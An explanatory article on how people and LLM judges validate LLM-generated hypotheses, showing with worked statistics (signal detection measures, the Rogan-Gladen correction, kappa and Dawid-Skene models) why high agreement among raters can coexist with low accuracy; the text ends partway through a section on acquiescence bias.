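# Human validation of LLM-generated hypotheses: rating protocols that separate agreement from accuracy

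## What is being checked and what would make it correct

In human validation of LLM-generated hypotheses, people judge statements that a large language model (LLM) has proposed about what explains or predicts something. The model may have read two sets of documents and proposed how they differ, or read a patient's records and proposed why a disease is getting worse. *A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery* (Alkan, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) follows the philosopher Karl Popper in defining a hypothesis as a tentative explanation or prediction that evidence could refute. LLMs can write dozens of hypotheses quickly, and researchers who need to sort them often turn to raters, who may be specialists or members of the public.

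Suppose a model reads news headlines with their click counts and proposes that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks. A researcher asks three people whether they agree, and all three do. This shows that they found the hypothesis believable, which is some evidence that it is true, since people who read the news know something about headlines. The strength of this evidence depends on how readily they would have agreed with a false statement, which the researcher didn't test.

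For headlines, data can settle the matter. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, tested hypotheses of this kind on records from Upworthy, a site that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article. In about 4,400 pairs of headlines not used to produce the hypotheses, those that referred to someone being surprised, shocked or unprepared did get more clicks. The effect was weak. The feature scored 0.56 at picking the winner of a pair, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Headlines that put a question directly to the reader got fewer clicks. Yet the claim that such questions draw readers in sounds about as reasonable as the claim about surprise, and three people could easily have agreed with it too.

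### Three kinds of hypothesis

What would make a hypothesis correct depends on what it is about. A hypothesis's *reference standard* is the independent fact, dataset, experiment or planted answer it is scored against. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), a paper on discovering unknown concepts, discusses the headline question alongside the question of which concepts an LLM represents while it does addition. The researcher cannot name either answer beforehand, but the two answers are checked differently.

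For a hypothesis about patterns in a dataset, the reference standard is held-out data, meaning cases from the same source that the model did not see when it wrote the hypothesis. Checking the hypothesis against the examples that suggested it is circular, because it can fit accidents of those examples. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), which generates hypotheses about how two models' outputs differ, reports how many hypotheses an LLM accepts on the same data that produced them. It treats this figure as a consistency check and measures accuracy separately. Testing on held-out data still requires some judgement, since someone must decide, for example, whether each headline "mentions surprise". Movva and colleagues used another language model for this labelling, so its errors carry over into the verdict on the hypothesis.

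**Explanations of a model's behaviour.** Researchers can intervene on the model and check whether its output changes as the explanation implies, which can expose a wrong explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an example in which researchers at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A map of the model's internal features suggested that a "Texas" feature became active on the way to the answer, "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put a California feature in its place, the model answered "Sacramento".

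Intervention also has limits. The features in the Dallas case belonged to a substitute network trained to imitate the original, although the researchers measured the effect in the original's answers. A successful intervention can also leave the wording of an explanation unproved. For example, an explanation might describe some internal state as the model's belief that it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that merely registers artificial-looking prompts would respond to the same manipulations in the same way. Another check is to test whether people who have read the explanation can predict what the model will do on new inputs. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls this counterfactual simulatability.

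**Scientific hypotheses.** A claim about why a disease progresses needs an experiment or a clinical study, which may take years and cost a great deal. Alkan and colleagues note that in many fields the ground truth is incomplete or does not exist yet. He and Chen (2025), in *From Reasoning to Learning*, separate the step of forming a hypothesis from the step of validating it. They write the task of forming one as finding an *h* such that

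*h* ⊨ (*o*₁ ∧ *o*₂ ∧ … ∧ *o*ₙ)

which means that if *h* holds, all the observations *o*₁ to *o*ₙ follow. Many different statements can meet this condition. A leaking pipe would account for a wet floor, and so would a spilt glass of water. It takes a further observation, such as a look at the pipe, to choose between them. Raters who see only the original observations can judge whether an explanation would fit, and a false explanation may fit perfectly well. The temptation to let an opinion stand in for the reference standard is strongest here, because the alternative is to wait.

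A mathematical conjecture with a machine-checked proof needs no raters at all, since a program has verified every step.

### Three things called "agreement"

Papers in this area use "agreement" for three quantities. The first is *endorsement*, where a rater says "agree" or "yes" to a hypothesis. The second is *inter-rater agreement*, where different raters give the same answer to the same item, whatever that answer is. The third is how well the ratings of an *LLM judge*, a language model that rates in place of people, match people's ratings.

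Inter-rater agreement varies widely with the task. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated LLM-generated text, and their scores correlated at 0.967 on average, close to the maximum of 1. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot in astronomy, people and models classified 90 items by outcome, with labels such as "answered" and "not addressed". One human annotator matched no other rater better than 0.17 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Some of the models matched one another at about 0.6, three times the level that comparison with the humans supported. Comparing models only with each other would have made the judge seem far more reliable than it was.

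Researchers usually justify replacing human raters with an LLM judge by showing that its ratings match theirs. For *RouterInterp* (2026), a method for explaining which parts of a language model handle which text, two people and an LLM labelled the same examples. The LLM matched the people about as well as they matched each other, and the researchers concluded that it could serve as a proxy for human judgement. The result supports that conclusion but doesn't show that the labels are accurate, because a good proxy for human judgement reproduces human mistakes. Agreement can also differ between questions. For *HypER* (2025), a system that generates hypotheses from scientific literature, expert and LLM ratings of 15 examples correlated moderately on clarity, but their rankings on feasibility were almost unrelated (−0.08).

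All three quantities can be high while accuracy is low:

In a set of ten hypotheses, three are true. Three raters and an LLM judge all endorse the same eight, of which two are true and six are false. The endorsement rate is 80%, and the raters agree with each other and with the judge 100% of the time, but their judgments are correct for 30% of the hypotheses.

The raters judged three items correctly, accepting two true hypotheses and rejecting one false one. Their agreement is still perfect after correcting for chance, with a kappa of 1.

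Figures from a real study lead to the same place by a less obvious route. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), research assistants and an LLM read conversations and marked whether a chatbot had raised particular considerations. The assistants matched each other 72.9% of the time, and the LLM matched them 79.0% of the time. If two raters make independent errors on a yes-or-no question and are right with probabilities *a* and *b*, they give the same answer with probability

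*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

since they match when both are right and when both are wrong. The researchers show that an accuracy of 0.84 for people and 0.93 for the LLM would produce the observed rates, apart from rounding. So, however, would accuracies of 0.16 and 0.07, because the formula gives the same result when *a* and *b* are swapped for 1 − *a* and 1 − *b*. The optimistic reading rests on an assumption from outside the data, that the raters are mostly right. This is safe enough when the question is whether a chatbot mentioned something and the transcript lies open in front of the rater. For a question such as whether a proposed disease mechanism is real, it is much less safe. Errors there are also unlikely to be independent, since people who have read the same textbooks tend to be wrong together, and shared errors push agreement up.

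### Plausibility and faithfulness

Research on explaining AI systems has terms for the difference between convincing and correct explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers were conflating two properties, which they defined following earlier work. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led the model to its output. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

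Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argued that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They extended the warning to tests of whether explanations help users. Suppose a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with its help by trusting the answers with the nicer-looking highlights, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model decided. They also asked researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and will therefore fail somewhere.

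The distinction is standard in work from 2026, which mostly applies it to text that LLMs write about themselves or other models. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts that a fluent rationale for someone's choice can be useful, for instance as a source of hypotheses, but denies that it identifies what produced the choice. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) splits a model-written account of a prognosis into single claims, so that each can pass or fail separately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) adds utility, or whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal, as a third property to measure.

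Researchers agree less on how to test faithfulness. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) calls for systematic intervention in place of subjective assessment. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that the usual interventions work on LLMs. Such tests typically delete or alter part of the input and observe the output, but removing a comma can change an LLM's answer, and altered text can make it refuse to answer. This is a good reason not to read much into a single test, but it is not a reason to use plausibility ratings instead. Those ratings depend on how well an explanation reads, which has little to do with the errors a noisy intervention makes.

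The same gap exists for hypotheses about headlines or diseases, where accuracy takes the place of faithfulness. Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson even though a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning.

### Interpretable, helpful, novel, true

A rating measures only what the rater was asked. For the published version of *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, three computational social scientists from outside the team answered two yes-or-no questions about each hypothesis: whether it helped them understand what predicts the outcome and was worth exploring further, and whether its meaning was clear enough to apply to new examples. By majority vote, they found 24 of 30 hypotheses helpful and 29 of 30 interpretable. They were not asked whether the hypotheses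 were true, and did not need to be, because they saw only hypotheses that had already passed the test on held-out data. The "29 of 30" figure counts hypotheses that were clear enough to apply, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a success rate for the hypotheses themselves.

A hypothesis can have one of these properties without the others. One of the competing methods in the same study proposed that restaurant reviews expressing disappointment with the overall experience carry low ratings. This is true and highly predictive but close to useless, because it restates what it is supposed to explain. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the reverse for hypotheses about how AI agents' behaviour changed during training. Those written by an LLM summariser received mean human ratings of 0.90 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 3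 of 14 proved both interpretable and useful for telling earlier from later stages of training. The exact share means little, because the sample was small and the observer in that test was itself an LLM, but the high ratings clearly did not predict the outcome.

Novelty is separate from accuracy, because a statement may be new either because nobody had noticed the pattern or because the pattern doesn't exist. He and Chen regard novelty and creativity scores as subjective and hard to transfer between fields.

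### The usual protocol

Studies differ in detail, but most rating exercises follow five steps.

1. The researchers sample hypotheses from the model's output. For *DN-Hypo-Pipeline* (2026), which derives research ideas from theoretical laws, they collected 72 ideas, 60 of them guided by such laws and the rest produced without them for comparison.
2. They recruit raters, often only a few. The same study used three people with doctorates in computer science or related fields, alongside four LLM judges.
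3. They show the raters some evidence or none. A rater may see the bare statement, a handful of supporting examples, or the model's own argument for it.
4. They collect answers on a short scale, typically yes or no, or 1 to 5. Some scales bundle several properties together: "validness" in *DN-Hypo-Pipeline* combines theoretical grounding with feasibility. Answers can also reflect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says.
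5. They report a mean score or the share of hypotheses that raters endorsed.

Alkan and colleagues describe refinements that have made such exercises more rigorous. Blind review removes one source of bias by hiding whether a person or a machine wrote the hypothesis, and formal scoring rubrics with several rounds of review raise inter-rater agreement. Neither gives raters hypotheses already known to be false, so the share they endorse mixes their hit rate on true hypotheses with their false-alarm rate on false ones, in proportions that cannot be recovered from the study.

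## How a high rate of agreement can hide low accuracy

Suppose a share *p* of a set of hypotheses is true. If raters have a hit rate of *H* on the true ones and a false-alarm rate of *F* on the false ones, their endorsement rate, *A*, is

*A* = *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*

Researchers observe *A*. They usually want to know *p*, or how well the raters can tell true from false, and a single equation with three unknowns gives them neither. Very different situations can produce an endorsement rate of 75%:

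| Raters | Share true (*p*) | *H* | *F* | Endorsement (*A*) | Share of endorsed hypotheses that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 75% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 75% | 100% |
| Weak, with a lean towards yes | 50% | 0.85 | 0.65 | 75% | 57% |
| Unable to tell true from false | 20% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 75% | 20% |

The last column is *pH*/*A*, the true endorsements divided by all endorsements.

The endorsement rate *A* does limit *F*. It is a weighted average of *H* and *F*, so it lies between them, and *F* cannot exceed *A* if raters do no worse than chance. If such raters endorse only 10% of a set, they accept at most 10% of the false hypotheses in it. If they endorse 75%, *F* could be anything from 0 to 0.75. A high endorsement rate is therefore less informative than a low one, although researchers tend to report it as good news.

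The rate of agreement also depends only weakly on the share of hypotheses that are true. Raters with *H* = 0.85 and *F* = 0.65 would endorse 85% of the hypotheses if all of them were true and 65% if all of them were false.

### Discrimination and the readiness to say yes

Signal detection theory gives psychologists a standard way to separate how well people distinguish two kinds of item from how readily they say yes. It began in studies of perception, where listeners reported whether they had heard a faint tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses in lie detection, medical diagnosis and jury decisions.

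In this theory, a rater finds each hypothesis more or less believable and endorses it if its believability passes a threshold called the criterion. True hypotheses seem more believable on average, but some sound odd, and some false ones sound convincing. A rater who lowers the criterion therefore endorses more true hypotheses and more false ones. To raise *H* and lower *F* at the same time, the rater has to get better at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

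The measures use a function *z*, which turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal (bell) curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so *z*(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies below one standard deviation above it, so *z*(0.84) ≈ 1, and likewise *z*(0.16) ≈ −1. Discrimination, written *d*′ ("d-prime"), and the response criterion, *c*, are then

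*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2

A *d*′ of 0 means that raters endorse true and false hypotheses equally often, and larger values mean that they tell the two apart better. A *c* of 0 means that raters favour neither yes nor no, and a negative *c* means that they lean towards yes.

Confusing the two causes practical problems. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that in 1949 the president of a radiological society described radiologists who classified the same X-rays differently, which the profession found disturbing and mysterious. The radiologists disagreed partly because they had different criteria. In another example, instructions about reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they distinguished the guilty from the innocent. Rewriting the instructions on a hypothesis-rating form could likewise change the endorsement rate substantially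 without making anyone's judgement better or worse.

*Beyond pass or fail* (2026) applied both measures to a version of the Turing test in which people and language models tried to tell human answers from AI ones. It reported *d*′, which measures the ability to tell them apart, separately from *c*, which measures any lean toward one verdict. GPT-5 had almost no lean (*c* = 0.02), whereas GPT-4 had shown a much larger one. A single percentage correct would have mixed that change with any change in ability.

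The separation assumes that believability follows a bell curve for true and for false hypotheses, and that the two curves have the same spread. If either assumption fails, *d*′ shifts somewhat when the criterion does. In a small study, raters might also endorse all ten of the true hypotheses, which makes *H* 1 and *z*(*H*) infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of endorsements and 1 to the number of hypotheses, separately for the true and the false hypotheses. In this example, *H* becomes 10.5/11, or about 0.95.

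### A four-point example

Suppose a panel rates 100 true and 100 false hypotheses on a four-point scale, with one rating for each hypothesis:

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 true hypotheses | 40 | 45 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 false hypotheses | 20 | 45 | 25 | 10 |

The panel endorses 150 of the 200 hypotheses (75%), and a paper might report that raters agreed with three quarters of the model's hypotheses. Only 85 of those 150 (57%) are true, compared with the 50% expected from picking hypotheses at random from the set.

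Here *H* is 0.85 and *F* is 0.65. Since *z*(0.85) ≈ 1.04 and *z*(0.65) ≈ 0.39, *d*′ is about 0.65 and *c* is about −0.71. The panel discriminates weakly and leans strongly towards yes. The weak discrimination lowers accuracy more than the lean does. With the same *d*′ and no lean, the panel would have had *H* ≈ 0.63 and *F* ≈ 0.37, and 63% of the hypotheses it endorsed would have been true.

The four-point scale gives more information than the split into "agree" and "disagree". Of the 60 hypotheses that received "strongly agree", 40 are true, or 67%. Of the 90 that received a plain "agree", half are true, so in this panel a plain "agree" provides no evidence that a hypothesis is true. Papers often add the two columns together, which hides this difference.

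A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve uses the whole scale. The researcher computes *H* and *F* three times, counting as endorsement first only "strongly agree", then "agree" or better, then anything except "strongly disagree". This gives three points:

- *F* = 0.20, *H* = 0.40
- *F* = 0.65, *H* = 0.85
- *F* = 0.90, *H* = 0.95

If these points are plotted with *F* on the horizontal axis and *H* on the vertical axis, and joined by straight lines from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the area under the line is about 0.64. An area of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. The area is the probability that a randomly drawn true hypothesis has a higher rating than a randomly drawn false one, counting a tie as half. Ties are common on a four-point scale, and in this example 31% of such pairs are tied.

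Stanislaw and Todorov point out that straight lines generally understate the area, because the real curve bulges above them. If the assumptions behind *d*′ hold, the area equals the share of the normal curve below *d*′/√2, which here is 0.68. The ratings also allow a rough test of those assumptions, since *d*′ should be the same at every cut. The three values are 0.59, 0.65 and 0.36. The last looks low, but it is based on only 15 "strongly disagree" ratings. If 4 true and 12 false hypotheses had received that rating, instead of 5 and 10, the last value would have been 0.58.

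A stricter panel that endorses 80% of the true hypotheses and 20% of the false ones has an endorsement rate of 50% on the same set, and 80% of what it endorses is true. Its *d*′ is 1.68 and its *c* is 0. The set looks much worse by the strict panel's endorsement rate than by the lenient panel's, although the hypotheses are the same and the strict panel's list is far more useful. If two research groups each rate their own model's hypotheses with their own panel, the difference between 75% and 50% may be due entirely to the panels.

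### More raters, same lean

The natural response to unreliable raters is to recruit more of them and take a majority vote. Suppose three raters from the lenient panel judge each hypothesis independently. The majority endorses a true hypothesis if all three say yes or exactly two do, which has probability

*H*³ + 3*H*²(1 − *H*)

With *H* = 0.85, this is about 0.94. The same formula applies to false hypotheses, where it raises the false-alarm rate from 0.65 to about 0.72. The endorsement rate rises from 75% to 83%, but the share of endorsed hypotheses that are true stays at 57%.

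In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority of independent jurors becomes more reliable as the jury grows, provided that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong. The lenient raters meet that condition only for true hypotheses, since each accepts a false hypothesis 65% of the time. As their panel grows, its majority comes closer to endorsing every hypothesis. Raters from the strict panel meet the condition for both true and false hypotheses. A majority vote among three of them has *H* ≈ 0.90 and *F* ≈ 0.10, and 90% of the hypotheses it endorses are then true.

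The extra votes from lenient raters do contain information, and a stricter rule can use some of it. If all three must say yes, *H* falls to 0.61 and *F* to 0.27. Of the endorsed hypotheses, 69% are then true, but the panel rejects 39% of the true ones. With a hundred independent raters, true hypotheses would get about 85 yes votes and false ones about 65, so a cutoff of 75 would separate them almost perfectly. However, a researcher who has not measured *H* and *F* cannot know that 75 is the right cutoff.

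This also assumes that every false hypothesis fools the same share of people, but some are much more persuasive than others. If a false statement is worded so well that 90% of people would accept it, a larger panel will estimate that share more precisely but still accept the statement.

### Correcting the endorsement rate

If the researcher does know *H* and *F*, the first equation in this section can be turned round. Grouping the terms that contain *p* gives

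*A* = *F* + *p*(*H* − *F*)

and therefore

*p* = (*A* − *F*)/(*H* − *F*)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease. If the lenient panel endorses 70% of a fresh batch of hypotheses, the correction gives *p* = (0.70 − 0.65)/(0.85 − 0.65) = 0.25, which would mean that a quarter of the batch was true.

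In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues use a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study put the test's hit rate at 0.941 and its false-alarm rate at 0.031, and correcting for these errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%. Even a good test roughly doubled the apparent rate, because most participants didn't have HIV and any positive result from them was a false alarm. The same would happen with a model that wrote mostly false hypotheses.

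Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the raw endorsement rate overstates the true share when *p* is below *F*/(*F* + 1 − *H*) and understates it above that point. The lenient panel's crossover is at 81%, so its endorsement rate is too high for almost any realistic set of hypotheses. The strict panel's crossover is at 50%, which is why its 50% endorsement rate matched the true share in the example. It misjudged one hypothesis in five, but its misses and false alarms cancelled out.

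**Use with LLM judges.** Since 2025 researchers have also applied the correction to LLM judges. They measure the judge's *H* and *F* on a calibration set with known correct labels, then use them to correct its verdicts on the full set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator for this setting. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the form above and requires the judge to beat random guessing.

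Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, used this method to find out how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism. GPT-5.4 labelled the 65,704 pairs of criticisms because there were too many to label by hand. On 164 pairs that people had also labelled, the model's hit rate was 0.871 and its false-alarm rate was 0.032. These are good figures, but only about 3% of the pairs from two human reviewers truly matched. At those error rates, the model would have flagged nearly 6% of them as matches, about twice the true share.

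Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two AI answers. They treated the votes as the truth and used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction brought the estimated win rates of all six models they examined closer to the rates based on the votes. Because the calibration used votes, the corrected figure estimates how often users would prefer a model's answers. Estimating how many hypotheses are true requires calibration labels from a reference standard, not from experts' endorsements.

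The correction divides by *H* − *F*, so it is unreliable when the two are close. If they are equal, *A* is the same whatever the true share is, and *p* cannot be recovered. If they are close but not equal, small errors in the rates become large errors in the estimate. In the example with 70% endorsement, the corrected share was 25%, but it would be 40% if the lenient panel's *F* were really 0.60 and zero if *F* were 0.70. For the strict panel, whose *H* − *F* is three times as large, an error of the same size in either direction would move an estimate of 25% only to 18% or 31%. With incompatible values, the formula can return a share below 0 or above 1, which Edwards and colleagues recommend treating as a sign that the assumed error rates do not fit the data.

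*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports an extreme case from a company whose AI agent takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, an automatic check meant to flag faulty ones flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. With no flags, the correction had nothing to work on. The LLM judge often noted suspected bugs, on 125 of 220 conversations in a later count, but the flags were missing partly because the check that decided whether a conversation passed never used the judge's quality ratings. *H* and *F* describe the whole procedure that produces the final yes or no, including what happens to a judgement after it is made.

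The correction can also fail when *H* and *F* are measured on items unlike the ones that need correcting. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two LLM judges mark answers by two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' raw marks put it about 12 points behind. A correction that used one set of error rates for both models made this error worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other. The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with *H* − *F* of 0.09 and 0.18, against 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. Measuring the rates separately for each model no longer gave a confidently wrong result, but the estimates were too uncertain to use. Another method, which starts from the human-labelled sample and gives the judge less weight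 the worse it performs, correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated the gap.

Lee and colleagues show that the calibration set may contain a different share of true items from the set under study, as long as raters judge true items the same way in both sets, and false items the same way in both. Researchers can therefore include as many false hypotheses as they need. But the condition on false items is hard to meet. If *F* is measured on unconvincing false hypotheses, it will be too low for convincing ones, and the correction will overestimate how many true hypotheses the model wrote. Rates measured on one model's hypotheses may not carry over to a newer model that writes more persuasively.

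### What kappa measures

Papers that report no *H* or *F* often report Cohen's kappa as evidence that their ratings are sound. Kappa compares how often two raters give the same answer, *P*ₒ, with how often they would do so by chance, *P*ₑ, given how frequently each says yes:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ)

Suppose two raters judge 100 hypotheses. Both endorse 80, both reject 14, and each endorses 3 that the other rejects. They agree on 94%, so *P*ₒ = 0.94. Each endorses 83%, so by chance they would both endorse a hypothesis 0.83 × 0.83 of the time and both reject one 0.17 × 0.17 of the time, which makes *P*ₑ about 0.72. Kappa is then about 0.79, which most readers would take as strong agreement.

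Kappa is calculated only from the two raters' judgments, so it would still be 0.79 if 40 of the 80 hypotheses they both endorsed were false.

It might seem that raters who matched so well could hardly be that wrong. Whether this is so depends on how their errors arise. For two raters with the same *H* and *F* whose errors are independent,

κ = *p*(1 − *p*)(*H* − *F*)²/[*A*(1 − *A*)]

If half the hypotheses in a set were true, two raters from the lenient panel would have a kappa of 0.05, and two from the strict panel would have 0.36. Independent raters with no lean toward either answer would have to be right about 94% of the time to reach 0.79. So if errors were independent, a high kappa would be good evidence of accuracy. But shared errors can produce the same table of answers, and therefore the same kappa, so the two cases can't be distinguished by kappa.

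Kappa can also be low when raters match almost all the time, which is known as the **prevalence paradox**. It happens when nearly every item falls into one category, because raters would then often match by chance. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials, nearly all of which had randomised individuals rather than communities. Their observed agreement was 84%, but their kappa was 0.04. Kim and colleagues recruited scientists to judge whether criticisms of papers were correct, and pairs of them matched on 85.8% of 908 items, with a kappa of 0.28. In *ragR* (2026), which tests software for evaluating AI-generated answers, two annotators differed on 1 of 30 statements, but their kappa was exactly 0 because one of them had said yes to every statement.

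Two members of the strict panel, judging independently, agree on 68% of hypotheses regardless of what share is true. Their kappa is 0.36 on a set that is 50% true but 0.10 on a set that is 95% true, even though their ability is the same. Comparing kappas between studies is therefore risky when one study rated raw model output and the other rated hypotheses that had already passed a filter.

Zec and colleagues recommend replacing kappa with Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one category dominates. AC1 was 0.88 for their own trials. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains the objection to kappa behind such alternatives, which is that raters may both say yes to most items because they correctly see that most deserve it, but kappa discounts this agreement as chance.

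Using AC1 instead of kappa creates a problem for hypothesis ratings. Two raters who ignore the hypotheses and say yes at random 90% of the time would match on 82% of items. Their kappa would be 0, as it should be, but their AC1 would be 0.78. AC1 can therefore be high simply because raters tend to say yes. When raters match often but kappa is low, the best reading is that they said yes to nearly everything, so their answers give little evidence that they can tell one hypothesis from another.

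### Estimating competence without a reference standard

Some statistical models go further than kappa and try to work out, from the ratings alone, which raters are good and which answers are right. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed the best-known one, for inferring patients' true responses from several recorded answers. It gives each rater a separate *H* and *F*. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips labelled for states such as boredom and engagement, describes the procedure in steps:

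1. Estimate the most likely correct label for each item from all the raters' answers.
2. Treat those labels as correct and compute each rater's error rates.
3. Re-estimate the labels, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results settle or a set number of rounds is complete.

In the third step, the model weights each rater's votes using their *H* and *F*. A yes multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by *H*/*F*, and a no multiplies them by (1 − *H*)/(1 − *F*). A yes from a member of the lenient panel multiplies the odds by 1.3 and a yes from a member of the strict panel by 4, so one strict yes counts for about as much as five lenient ones. A lenient rater's no changes the odds more than their yes does, cutting them by more than half. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the model for combining labels from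 several LLMs and notes that it outperforms majority voting when the LLMs' error patterns differ.

Cultural consensus theory, which Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced in 1986, comes from anthropology. An anthropologist who asks villagers which illnesses are contagious may not know the local answers and wants to learn both the answers and who knows them best. In the simplest version for yes-or-no questions, each person knows the answer with probability *D*, called competence, and otherwise guesses evenly. After a correction for guessing, the rate at which two people match equals the product of their competences. Three people are then enough to solve for each one:

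*D*₁ = √(*M*₁₂ × *M*₁₃/*M*₂₃)

where *M*₁₂ is the corrected match rate between persons 1 and 2, and so on. Suppose persons 1 and 2 match on 78% of questions, 1 and 3 on 70%, and 2 and 3 on 67.5%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 corrects for guessing and gives 0.56, 0.40 and 0.35. The competences come out as 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, without anyone having looked up an answer.

This calculation assumes that raters who don't know the answer guess evenly between yes and no, which may not hold for raters of hypotheses. Three independent members of the lenient panel would match one another on 64.5% of a set in which half the hypotheses are true. The formula would put their competence at 0.54, which implies that they are right 77% of the time, when they are actually right 60% of the time. The estimate is too high because some of their agreement comes from a shared habit of saying yes rather than from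 shared knowledge. Later versions of the theory also estimate response bias, and the Dawid–Skene model allows for it from the start.

Neither model can account for errors that raters share on particular hypotheses. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model, which is that raters' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states a further part of this assumption, that a rater's answer depends on the item only through its true label. For hypotheses, this means that a given rater is equally likely to accept any false one. That is hard to believe when a language model writes fluent text, because a well-argued false hypothesis will fool many more raters than a clumsy one.

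When the assumption fails, the model can assign high confidence to wrong answers. In the earlier example of ten hypotheses, three raters endorsed the same eight and were right about only three of the ten. From those answers, a Dawid–Skene model would label the eight true and the other two false, and would estimate that all three raters are perfectly accurate. The model finds two groups of hypotheses that raters treat differently, and here it labels the convincing ones "true" and the unconvincing ones "false".

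Giving each item its own difficulty does not solve this. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* describes an extension called GLAD, in which rater *m* labels item *i* correctly with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*α*ₘ*β*ᵢ)), where *α* is the rater's ability and *β* is the item's easiness. A negative *β* would describe a misleading item, on which more able raters do worse. But a false hypothesis with *β* = −2 produces the same pattern of answers as a true one with *β* = 2, so the ratings alone cannot show whether the experts were right or all made the same mistake.

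Panels of language models may be especially prone to high agreement with low accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers of the same paper made the same criticism in about 21% of the pairs they compared, against 3% for two human reviewers. Many of those shared criticisms were correct, so the 21% is not a rate of shared error. It does suggest that several LLM judges provide much less independent evidence than their number implies.

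The anthropologist wants to find shared belief, so a model that recovers it succeeds. Researchers could properly score a hypothesis about what a community believes in the same way. But for a hypothesis about why a disease progresses, the raters' consensus may be correct or may be a common misconception. To find out which, researchers need at least some hypotheses whose truth they know from another source.

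## Rating scales and question wording

How readily raters say yes depends partly on the design of the rating form. Survey researchers have studied this effect for decades by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of the same question. Most of their questions concern politics, health or work, so their results are only indirect evidence about hypothesis ratings.

### Yes-saying

In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) count more than a hundred studies in which acquiescence led some people to agree with almost any statement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites survey researcher Jon Krosnick's estimate that the effect is around 10%.

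Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, asked 53 questions about political facts, rumours and conspiracy theories in six surveys in the United States and China. For each question, respondents saw either a statement or its reverse, chosen at random. If people answered from settled beliefs, the share accepting a statement would equal the share rejecting its reverse, but the share accepting was larger for 52 of the 53 questions.

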